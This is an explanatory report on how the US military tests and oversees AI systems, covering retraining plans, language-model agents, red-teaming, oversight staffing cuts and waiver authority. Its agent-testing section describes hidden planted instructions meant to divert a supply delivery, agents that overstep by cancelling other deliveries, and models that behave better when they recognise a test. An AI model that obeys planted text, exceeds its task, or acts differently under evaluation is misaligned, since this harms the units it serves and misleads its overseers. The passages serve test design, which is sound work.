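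In August 2025, FDA issued a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the new edition also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

The resupply vehicle's program could put a similar agreement in its test plan, allowing retraining on more images from the same camera and region if the new detector's miss rate is no more than half a percentage point above the original's. Suppose testers run both versions on 5,000 withheld frames, each showing a different person. The new version misses 20 people the original found and finds 15 the original missed. Its miss rate is 0.1 points higher, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 0.3 points, so it passes this part of the protocol. The agreement should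 also set limits for dusk, snow and other difficult conditions, and state how many new encounters testers must stage.

Advance approval works best for changes that somebody can foresee. An enemy may change its camouflage every week to avoid detection, whereas hospital patients don't try to defeat the devices that monitor them. Maven retrained its models overnight in 2022 because the war in Ukraine was in unfamiliar terrain, and a plan that allowed only more desert images would not have covered that change. American personnel passed what they found to Ukrainian forces, who decided whether to fire, so people could catch a retrained model's mistakes before anyone used a weapon. Nobody makes that check for the resupply vehicle when someone steps onto the track. If the vehicle's program needs to field an emergency update before testing is finished, it could keep the vehicle on fenced routes until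 then.

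## Testing generative models and AI agents

The resupply vehicle's detector does one job, and reviewers can check its answers against the picture. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can do many, including summarizing a medical record, drafting an order or writing software. They are a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or code. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned in training. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different answers.

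An agent is a model that can call other software, read the result and decide what to do next, often for many steps. Suppose the army uses a language model to schedule its resupply vehicles. The model could work as an assistant that reads units' requests and drafts a delivery plan for an officer, or as an agent that also checks the stock, reserves vehicles and sends the orders.

### Where the test plan stops fitting

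The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. Most leading language models fall under both exclusions because they are generative and developers refine them with reinforcement learning. The manual's drafters planned to add such systems once test procedures had matured. The manual still requires detailed test plans to consider hallucinations (invented or unfounded statements), although these are mainly a problem in the models it excludes.

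A program could follow the manual anyway, but several of its provisions fit a commercial language model badly.

| What the manual calls for | The difficulty | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision and recall | Many different delivery plans can be good, so no answer key lists them all | Officers score each plan against written criteria |
| An independent dataset that shares nothing with the training data | Vendors seldom disclose their training data, which may include any published test | Testers write new tasks and keep them private |
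| Access to trained parameters and training methods | Vendors guard these as trade secrets | Testers rely on the system's behavior, and the contract secures logs |
| A record of which version testers measured | The vendor can change the model or its filters on its own servers | The contract fixes the version and requires notice of changes |

The lack of an answer key was already a problem when the CDAO hired Scale AI to develop test methods for language models. DefenseScoop (2024) explained that a model might give five factually accurate answers to one prompt, but differences in wording could change the meaning. Part of Scale AI's solution was to build withheld datasets with help from defense personnel.

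A program may also lose access to its model. In early 2026, during a dispute over usage limits, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. A scheduling system built on Anthropic's Claude would have needed a different model, and its existing test results would no longer have applied.

### Guidance in place of rules

Guidance and research have filled part of the gap. The CDAO ran a task force on generative AI from August 2023 until late 2024. Its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) listed limited test techniques among the technology's problems and recommended putting test teams inside pilot projects. Testers would then see what people use a model for, which is hard to predict when the model can do almost any text task.

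The office also released a toolkit, announced in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), that adds new questions and 33 tools to the earlier Responsible AI Toolkit. It includes a guide that helps teams decide whether generative AI suits a job. Generative AI may not suit much of the scheduling job, because assigning loads to 50 vehicles is a standard optimization problem that conventional software can solve, giving the same answer every time. A language model would be more useful for reading requests that units have written in their own words.

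AIRC (2025), a January 2025 summary of Pentagon-sponsored research, called testing of language models "nascent". By that September, SERC (2025), a presentation on the website of a systems engineering research center, described using the hazard analysis method STPA on models that look up documents before answering. Even experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch, so the team wrote general scenarios that testers can reuse.

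### The medical red-teaming pilot

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. For a pilot officials announced in January 2025, the CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from across the military. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025), these volunteers tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They used fictional patients instead of real records, and the organizers masked the models' names to prevent bias.

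The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per person, including some related to patients' demographics. The announcement did not include the number of conversations, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it. Officials also did not publish the severity of the findings or how the three models compared, so a hospital could not use the results to choose a model.

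The pilot is more useful as a source of test cases. Clinicians can recognize a dangerous omission that a software tester would miss, and the CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. It was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises.

### Scoring tasks without an answer key

*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) gives defense testers detailed advice on testing systems that answer from a set of documents. It advises them to break a user's job into tasks, then vary the conditions that could affect the result, such as the user's experience, typing errors in the request, and documents that are outdated or contradict each other.

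Some test questions should contain a false assumption or have "no" as the right answer, because training on human ratings can make a model too ready to agree with its user. Others should have no answer in the documents, so that the right response is "I don't know". For example, testers might ask two assistants 200 questions about supply rules, of which the documents answer 150. Assistant A gets 147 of those right but invents answers to 45 of the other 50. Assistant B gets 141 right and correctly declines to answer 48 of the other 50. A would score higher on the answerable questions alone (98% to 94%), but B would score higher on all 200 (about 95% to 76%).

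Since outputs vary, testers also repeat the same question. Ten differently worded summaries may all be acceptable, but it is a problem if the model switches between acceptable and unacceptable answers, or changes a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" O'Brien also suggests comparing how well and how fast people do a task with and without the model. If officers make good plans 95% of the time alone but 92% with the assistant, the assistant has made planning worse, even if its drafts look good.

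General benchmarks are a poor substitute for these tests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The figures come from an April 2025 paper, and vendors have since released several generations of models, so they are not a reliable guide to current error rates. A newer average wouldn't show how reliable the scheduling assistant is either, because the assistant works from the army's own stock records, not from memory.

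### Thirty days from release

In the January 2026 strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The memorandum made vendors' ability to support that pace a primary criterion in future purchases. It also required metrics for deployment speed, usage, mission impact and model "objectivity", but set no limit on errors.

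National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the White House issued in June, calls for making the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". It also requires rigorous testing and directs agencies to choose AI suited to its intended use. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum mandates deployment within a month, but the 30-day figure appears only in the January strategy.

Adding new vendors has taken much longer. In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a new target date. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both models arrived on August 31. That was almost nine months after the first announcement, though updating a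 model from an approved vendor could be much faster.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. Both new models are cleared to handle sensitive unclassified data, but that clearance doesn't show whether either can plan a delivery.

Suppose testers write 200 scheduling tasks and run each one five times, producing 1,000 plans. Two officers score every plan, each taking ten minutes per plan. The hypothetical schedule below shows how long the test takes with four people working six hours a day.

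| Step | First model, working days | Next model, reusing the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check tasks, at four hours each | 33 | 4, to replace 25 old tasks |
| Connect the model and run the tasks | 5 | 2 |
| Score 1,000 plans | 14 | 14 |
| Study the failures and rerun tasks after fixes | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 62 | 25 |

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so even the second test would finish late. If software could score half of the plans, for example by checking quantities and arrival times, the total would fall to 18 days. The 30-day aim is therefore realistic for a use that already has a well-maintained test, but not for a new use. Early access to a vendor's model would also help, since the 30 days start at public release.

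The test is also fairly small. A model that produces a dangerous plan in 1% of tasks has a 13% chance of completing 200 tasks without producing one. Running every task five times adds little evidence, as with repeated drives through one scene.

### How an agent's errors add up

Suppose the scheduling agent takes 50 steps to turn a batch of requests into orders and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and any one spoils the result, it finishes correctly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To finish correctly 95% of the time, it could make only about one error per 1,000 steps.

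Real errors are rarely independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower:

- **Errors cluster in hard jobs.** If nine batches in ten cause no errors and the tenth has an error rate of 10% per step, the average is still 99%. But the agent completes about 90% of batches correctly.
- **The agent corrects itself.** If it notices and repairs four errors out of five before they matter, it also completes about 90%.
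- **Long jobs get harder.** If the agent succeeds on 99% of the first 25 steps but only 97% of the last 25, because it has more to keep track of, it completes about 36%.

One mistake can also lead to others. An agent that reads "500 liters" as "5,000" may reserve extra vehicles and then cancel other units' deliveries to free them. The formula counts this as one failed run, but the damage grows with every step until somebody notices. Testers therefore need to test agents on whole jobs and record how much harm each failure causes.

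Testers also need to run each job several times. An agent with a 90% success rate might succeed nine times out of ten on every job, or it might always succeed on nine jobs out of ten and always fail on the other. In the first case, it would succeed five times in a row on only 59% of jobs, compared with 90% in the second. The second kind of agent is easier to use safely, since the army can avoid giving it the jobs it fails.

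Testers need to check how an agent reached its result as well as whether the result is correct. For example, an agent told to get water delivered on time might do it by canceling a medical delivery. To catch this, testers can give the agent a copy of the ordering system with fictional stock, then check every record it changed.

Red-teaming an agent includes planting instructions in what it reads. An enemy with access to a unit's account could send a request with hidden text telling a supply agent to divert a water delivery. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is about 63%. Testers should count diverted orders, because an agent may reply normally while following the planted instruction. A rule in conventional software that blocks any change of destination without an officer's approval would protect the delivery even when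 the agent follows the planted instruction, as long as the officer checks the change before approving it.

Some models can recognize a test, and researchers have found that models sometimes behave better when they appear to have done so. Good test results may therefore overstate how well they will behave in service. Testers can make recognition less likely by using realistic records and ordinary requests, with no obvious traps. They can also compare the agent's test logs with its logs from real work. If the agent exceeds its permissions in one test run per 1,000 but in ten real jobs per 1,000, the tests understate the problem, whether or not recognition is the cause.

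### Shared tests

If every program has to build its own test, few will finish within 30 days. In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on any vendor's model and scores the results. The announcement's aim is to assess new models "as they are released", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

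The project, MYSTIC DEPOT, would include benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that the agencies also want automated red-teaming, simulated network failures, and comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These would cover much of what the scheduling agent needs, but the solicitation only lists what the government hopes to buy.

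Memorandum 11 required the Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by October 3. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified. The White House also ordered a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, if Congress funds it. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum provides no money for assurance and puts no office in charge of it. They are right about assurance as a whole, but the memorandum does assign responsibility for the test methods.

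A civilian platform is further along. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports the July launch of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, in which participation is voluntary. Outside organizations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the withheld data and posts the scores. Keeping the data unpublished largely solves the problem of models being trained on test data.

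NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which ask a model to answer in text about an image:

| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data used to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety emergencies | 3,000 | A cost that combines detection errors |

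With 10,000 independent trials, a measured error rate of 5% would have a margin of about 0.4 percentage points either way. But none of the tests is military or requires an agent to carry out a long job. NIST began with results from a single model and plans to expand in four phases. Anyone who accepts the rules can contribute data, so an army could in principle offer an unclassified supply task.

NIST has also drafted a four-stage process that organizations can use to design assessments around their own goals, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The comment period ended on October 6. For a specialized use such as military scheduling, a method for building tests may be more useful than another set of general scores.

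### Field first or test first

Supporters of rapid fielding argue that real users find problems that testers don't think of. The January strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years". Having many users makes some faults easier to find. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the portal's use in September. Among 2 million users, a fault that affects one in 100,000 each week would reach about 20 people, while a red team of 200 would have only a 0.2% chance of encountering it.

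Waiting for testing to finish also has drawbacks. The old model stays in use while testers examine the new one, even if the new one makes fewer mistakes. Staff who have no approved tool may turn to a public one. Task Force Lima recommended expanding secure platforms partly to keep sensitive information out of commercial services.

However, feedback works only if users notice the error. A travel form with the wrong date gets sent back, which reveals the mistake, but an officer who accepts a plausible but wrong fuel figure won't know to report it. O'Brien notes that models can present incorrect answers confidently, and people tend to rely too much on an aid that is usually right.

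Some errors also cause harm before any feedback arrives. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. If 1% of such a list were wrong, people would have to catch about ten bad targets in a day. Kane and Chaudhry support removing needless barriers, but argue that skipping evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has identified how it fails.

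Other critics want firm limits set before purchase. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, used public test results to argue that four companies' commercial models would probably miss the usual defense thresholds for critical uses. Her judgment applied to the models available then, and later models need their own tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes standard safety thresholds in procurement, as well as red-teaming before deployment.

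The case for speed is strongest for uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice and reverse. A general-purpose model has many such uses, but a model used for travel forms can also be used for targeting without any change to its parameters. Approval should therefore cover the specific use, including what the model may read and do, as well as the model itself.

For the scheduling system, the army could let officers draft plans with a new model within 30 days if they check the quantities and destinations against the original requests. The agent that sends orders would stay on the old version until the new one had passed its task tests. Meanwhile, the new version could process the same requests without sending any orders. At 20 batches a day, four weeks would give testers 560 pairs of results to compare. They should also score a random sample of the pairs that agree, to catch mistakes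 that both versions make.

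## Who checks the plans, and whether programs follow them

A testing rule has little effect unless someone can reject a plan that breaks it. For the largest US programs, the law gives that power to the director of the operational test office (DOT&E). For most others, the military department that wants the system also approves its test plan.

### Plan approval and the oversight list

A program manager drafts the test plan with a working group of developmental testers, operational testers and users. The military department's test agency and acquisition officials then review and sign it. DOT&E must also approve the plan if the program is on its oversight list.

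For major programs, Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, requires that approval to be in writing. After the test, the director must report separate judgments on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable. If the resupply vehicle stopped for every dummy but testers never tried it in snow, the director could accept the results and still report that the testing was inadequate.

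A program counts as major mainly because of its cost, with a threshold of hundreds of millions of dollars for development alone. The director can also designate a smaller program as major for oversight purposes, so the list can include cheap but risky systems. The legal definition excludes the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding that should take no more than about five years. Those programs come under central oversight only if the director adds them.

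Fifty resupply vehicles at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, far too little for the program to count as major. Without a designation, the Army's test agency would run the operational test and Army officials would approve the plan. That agency is separate from the program office, but both answer to the Army's leaders. The Army would still have to follow the Department of Defense's AI test manual, but nobody outside the Army would have to check that the plan did so.

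### The 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor staffing within seven days. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential functions that were not required by law and did not help get the best systems to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

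Salaries can account for only a small part of that. The office went from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and even at $250,000 each, cutting those 96 positions would save $24 million a year. The rest would have to come from contractors and other spending. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth who had produced the estimate. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), they complained that the department had not provided any analysis to justify the reorganization.

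Accounts of the cut use different baselines. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of the 126 authorized positions were occupied. The order therefore cut the number of positions by 76% and the number of civilians working there by 72%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes a defense official who counted 94 staff, including 12 from the military. By that count, the order cut just over half the staff.

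Military Times later described a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. But Hegseth had allowed 30 civilians and 15 military staff, which also adds up to 45, so the figure may not mean that DOT&E regained any civilians.

### What GAO found at the test office

From January to June 2026, GAO audited the reorganization. It examined staffing data, which it judged reliable enough for the purpose, and interviewed officials. It also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that supplies DOT&E with analysts and manages its test data. This evidence can show whether DOT&E has enough people, but not whether it has approved bad test plans.

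| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 | Staffing data |
| The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025 | Program counts |
| The list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026 | Program counts |
| Staff took on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both | Accounts from action officers, who assess individual programs |
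| A halt to contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months | Action officers' accounts |
| Weapons are more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls | Action officers' judgment, with no confirmed case |
| Military departments could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire testing | Action officers' concern |

The counts support what the action officers said about their workload. Before the cut, there were about 2.1 listed programs for each authorized civilian position. Afterward there were 5.8, although the list had shrunk by a third. These ratios are crude because they include administrative staff and leave out contractors and military personnel.

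Military Times reports that programs left the oversight list because they had finished testing, been canceled or merged with others, or because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. The shorter list therefore doesn't by itself show that dangerous programs escaped oversight. The last reason is the hardest to judge from outside, since an understaffed office has an incentive to reach that conclusion.

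The low coverage of middle-tier efforts is a stronger sign of a gap. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of these efforts, yet only about one in seven was on its oversight list two years later. Some of the rest may be too small or simple to need central review, but the middle-tier route suits new AI systems because it was designed for rapid prototypes.

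Losing expertise can matter as much as losing staff. Action officers pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise. The reorganization also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose name suggests it handled AI. A reviewer of the resupply vehicle's plan, for example, has to notice that nearly identical video frames could end up in both the training and the independent test sets. An officer with six programs and no background in machine learning could easily miss that.

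The office also lost its senior executive deputies, who had roughly the standing of two-star generals when they dealt with the military departments. More junior officers now do those jobs alongside their own. Rank matters somewhat in practice because a deputy may have to tell a general that a program needs another 2,000 test runs.

GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs, whether DOT&E has enough authority over its own staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own repository of test data. The Pentagon gave only technical comments on the draft. According to GAO, DOT&E was analyzing its workforce and workload by June 2026 in response to a congressional inquiry. DOT&E had missed an earlier deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing.

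Hegseth had defended his approach more broadly in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying and said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The idea is that troops are safer with an imperfect new weapon than with an old one. Testing is usually how the military finds out whether that is true of a particular weapon.

### Ten AI projects and their guidance

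GAO's October 2026 review examined how well AI projects follow the department's guidance on responsible AI. That guidance turns the department's ethical principles into six tenets on matters such as governance, requirements and the workforce. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not a department instruction. Projects that ignore the tenets may therefore not be breaking any rule.

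The auditors surveyed ten defense organizations about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most of the results below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten organizations |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step to apply this tenet |
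| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Requirements | Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets |
| Monitoring | Seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after fielding, and three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, and four had not |

Officials gave these answers about their own projects, so the answers don't show whether, for instance, the seven monitoring plans would detect drift. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. Even so, a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its model is unlikely to have budgeted for the people and data links that monitoring needs.

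GAO chose the ten projects from a much larger number. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. GAO warned that its results cannot be generalized to the whole department. Even if it had picked the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The survey ended in August 2025, so it can't show the effect of the January 2026 AI strategy.

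Staffing figures are firmer evidence that central support is weak. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest while the division was being restructured. The CDAO's own records listed 29 of 64 planned lines of work as unfinished in April. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials at four organizations said collaboration could have helped them during that time.

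GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's role and meeting schedule and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by October 22, according to NPR. Meanwhile, demand for evaluation was growing. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the number of approved suppliers of advanced AI models on the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure.

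### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

The January strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Department of War must eliminate obstacles to rapid fielding. It requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

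The under secretary also oversees developmental testing and, since August 2025, the CDAO. The same official is therefore responsible for getting AI into service quickly, for some of the testing that could delay it, and for the board that can waive the rules. DOT&E does not report to the under secretary.

The table shows how the board's authority applies to the main testing requirements. The last column is an interpretation, because the strategy does not list what the board may waive.

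| Requirement | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before a major weapon goes beyond low-rate production | Statute | Congress |
| DOT&E's written approval of the plan for that testing | Statute | Congress |
| Some testing in the field, since computer simulation alone doesn't count as operational testing | Statute | Congress |
| Live-fire testing of major munitions and of major systems designed to protect their users | Statute | The Secretary, who must certify to Congress that full testing would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
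| Senior reviews of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need, and possibly the board |
| Data cards, independent test datasets and plans for monitoring | AI test manual | The board, and DOT&E for programs on its list |
| Formal acceptance of safety risks under MIL-STD-882E | Department policy | Probably the board |

The testing statutes cover weapons in general and don't mention training data, drift or retraining, so nearly all the AI-specific requirements are in documents that the board can waive. The resupply vehicle isn't a major program and has no crew to protect, so the statutory requirements in the table wouldn't apply unless DOT&E's director designated it. Without that designation, the board could waive almost every test requirement for the vehicle.

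A major program would keep more protection, because even if the board excused it from having an independent test dataset, DOT&E's director could still reject its operational test plan as inadequate. But to use that power, the director needs staff who can recognize what is missing and explain why it matters.

There appears to be no public record of the board waiving an AI testing requirement. It may still have done so, because the strategy doesn't require it to publish its decisions. A simple remedy would be to record each waiver in the test plan, with the reason, an expiration date and the name of whoever accepted the risk. Later evaluators could then distinguish tests that the program failed to run from tests that an official had decided to skip.

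Kane and Chaudhry support much of the board's work and say the removal of some barriers was long overdue. They also note that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The board had six months in which it could waive rules for those projects, so the rules were probably not the only cause of the delays.

### What Congress has required

President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Several of its provisions affect who checks AI testing:

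- **DOT&E's budget.** Section 904 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, including money for outside research centers. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August argued that the department was not meeting this requirement.
- **AI models.** Section 1533 calls for a team from across the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The deadline for setting up the team was June 2026, and the framework is due a year later.
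- **Autonomous weapons.** The notification rule in Section 1061 applies to waivers of the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, not to every waiver that the Barrier Removal Board might grant.

The budget provision sets no minimum number of staff, so the department can argue that 30 civilians are enough. The August letter also accused the department of ignoring Congress's intent by removing DOT&E's annual reports from its website. The law the letter quotes requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, which is a strong argument that such a version must exist but a weaker argument that the department must post it online.

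Bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. The House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported in June, has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose loss of rank GAO had examined. It would also create regional test hubs and a test and evaluation repository. The House Armed Services Committee explains that the repository would cover test facilities the military could use. The repository would make testing easier to arrange, but it wouldn't be the government repository for test data that GAO asked about.

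A Senate bill would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the legislative tracking site PolicyRisk. The command's specialists would probably understand the technology better than a general test agency does. But if the commander were also responsible for getting robots into service, the separation between buyer and tester would be weaker.

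On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it described as negotiated text for the fiscal 2027 act. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House released its own version the same day. The June provisions remain proposals until Congress passes a final act.

### Lives lost to delay and to untested systems

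The strongest case for speed is that troops keep dying while they wait for a better system. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles to protect them from roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't begin buying such vehicles in large numbers until 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them his top priority. Gates later credited them with saving thousands of lives. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed that. They found that the mine-resistant vehicles had not saved noticeably more lives than cheaper armored vehicles.

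The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had failed to act promptly on the Marines' request, so testing was not the main cause of the delay. Once the purchase became urgent, testers set off explosives under candidate vehicles, and production went ahead while more tests continued. The case supports faster decisions and testing in parallel with production, but not skipping tests.

A broader DOT&E review in 2011 reached a similar conclusion. Of the 67 delayed programs it examined, 56 had performance problems that showed up in testing, and only eight had delays caused by difficulties in conducting the tests. DOT&E had an interest in that result, and a program manager might reply that some of the problems were too minor to justify a delay, but canceling a test would have left those problems in the weapons.

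The M16 rifle is a classic example of harm from inadequate testing. Early in the Vietnam War, many M16s jammed in combat, and some soldiers died with jammed rifles beside them. In 1967, a House subcommittee blamed much of the trouble on a change of gunpowder that the Army had not tested adequately in the rifle. After the change, earlier test results were a poor guide to the rifle troops received, and retraining an AI model causes the same problem.

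The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that fielding faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than any savings from the 2025 staff cuts. That is plausible for large purchases. The Army and Marine Corps planned to buy about 58,000 Joint Light Tactical Vehicles, so a fault that cost $5,200 per vehicle to fix would use up a year of the claimed savings. But nobody has yet linked a specific fault in a fielded weapon to the cuts.

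The resupply vehicle example shows what each side needs to establish. Suppose convoys with human drivers lose one soldier every ten days. A good fleet of 50 uncrewed vehicles would fail to stop for a person once in 10,000 encounters and kill someone about every 100 days. A bad fleet would fail 30 times in 10,000 and kill someone about every three days, a difference that a three-week test can detect.

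Waiting for the test leads to about two extra deaths if the vehicles are good. Fielding bad vehicles immediately leads to about four extra deaths in the first three weeks and 20 in the first 100 days. If the army would discover the problem within three weeks anyway, fielding first saves lives on average as long as the chance of a bad fleet is below about 31%. If discovery would take 100 days, that limit drops to about 9%.

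This calculation counts every death equally, although the delay would kill soldiers and the bad vehicles might mostly kill villagers, who had no say in the decision. It also shows why officials should make sure that someone will watch for failures in service before they waive a test. In three of the ten AI projects that GAO examined, officials did not know whether anyone would do this.
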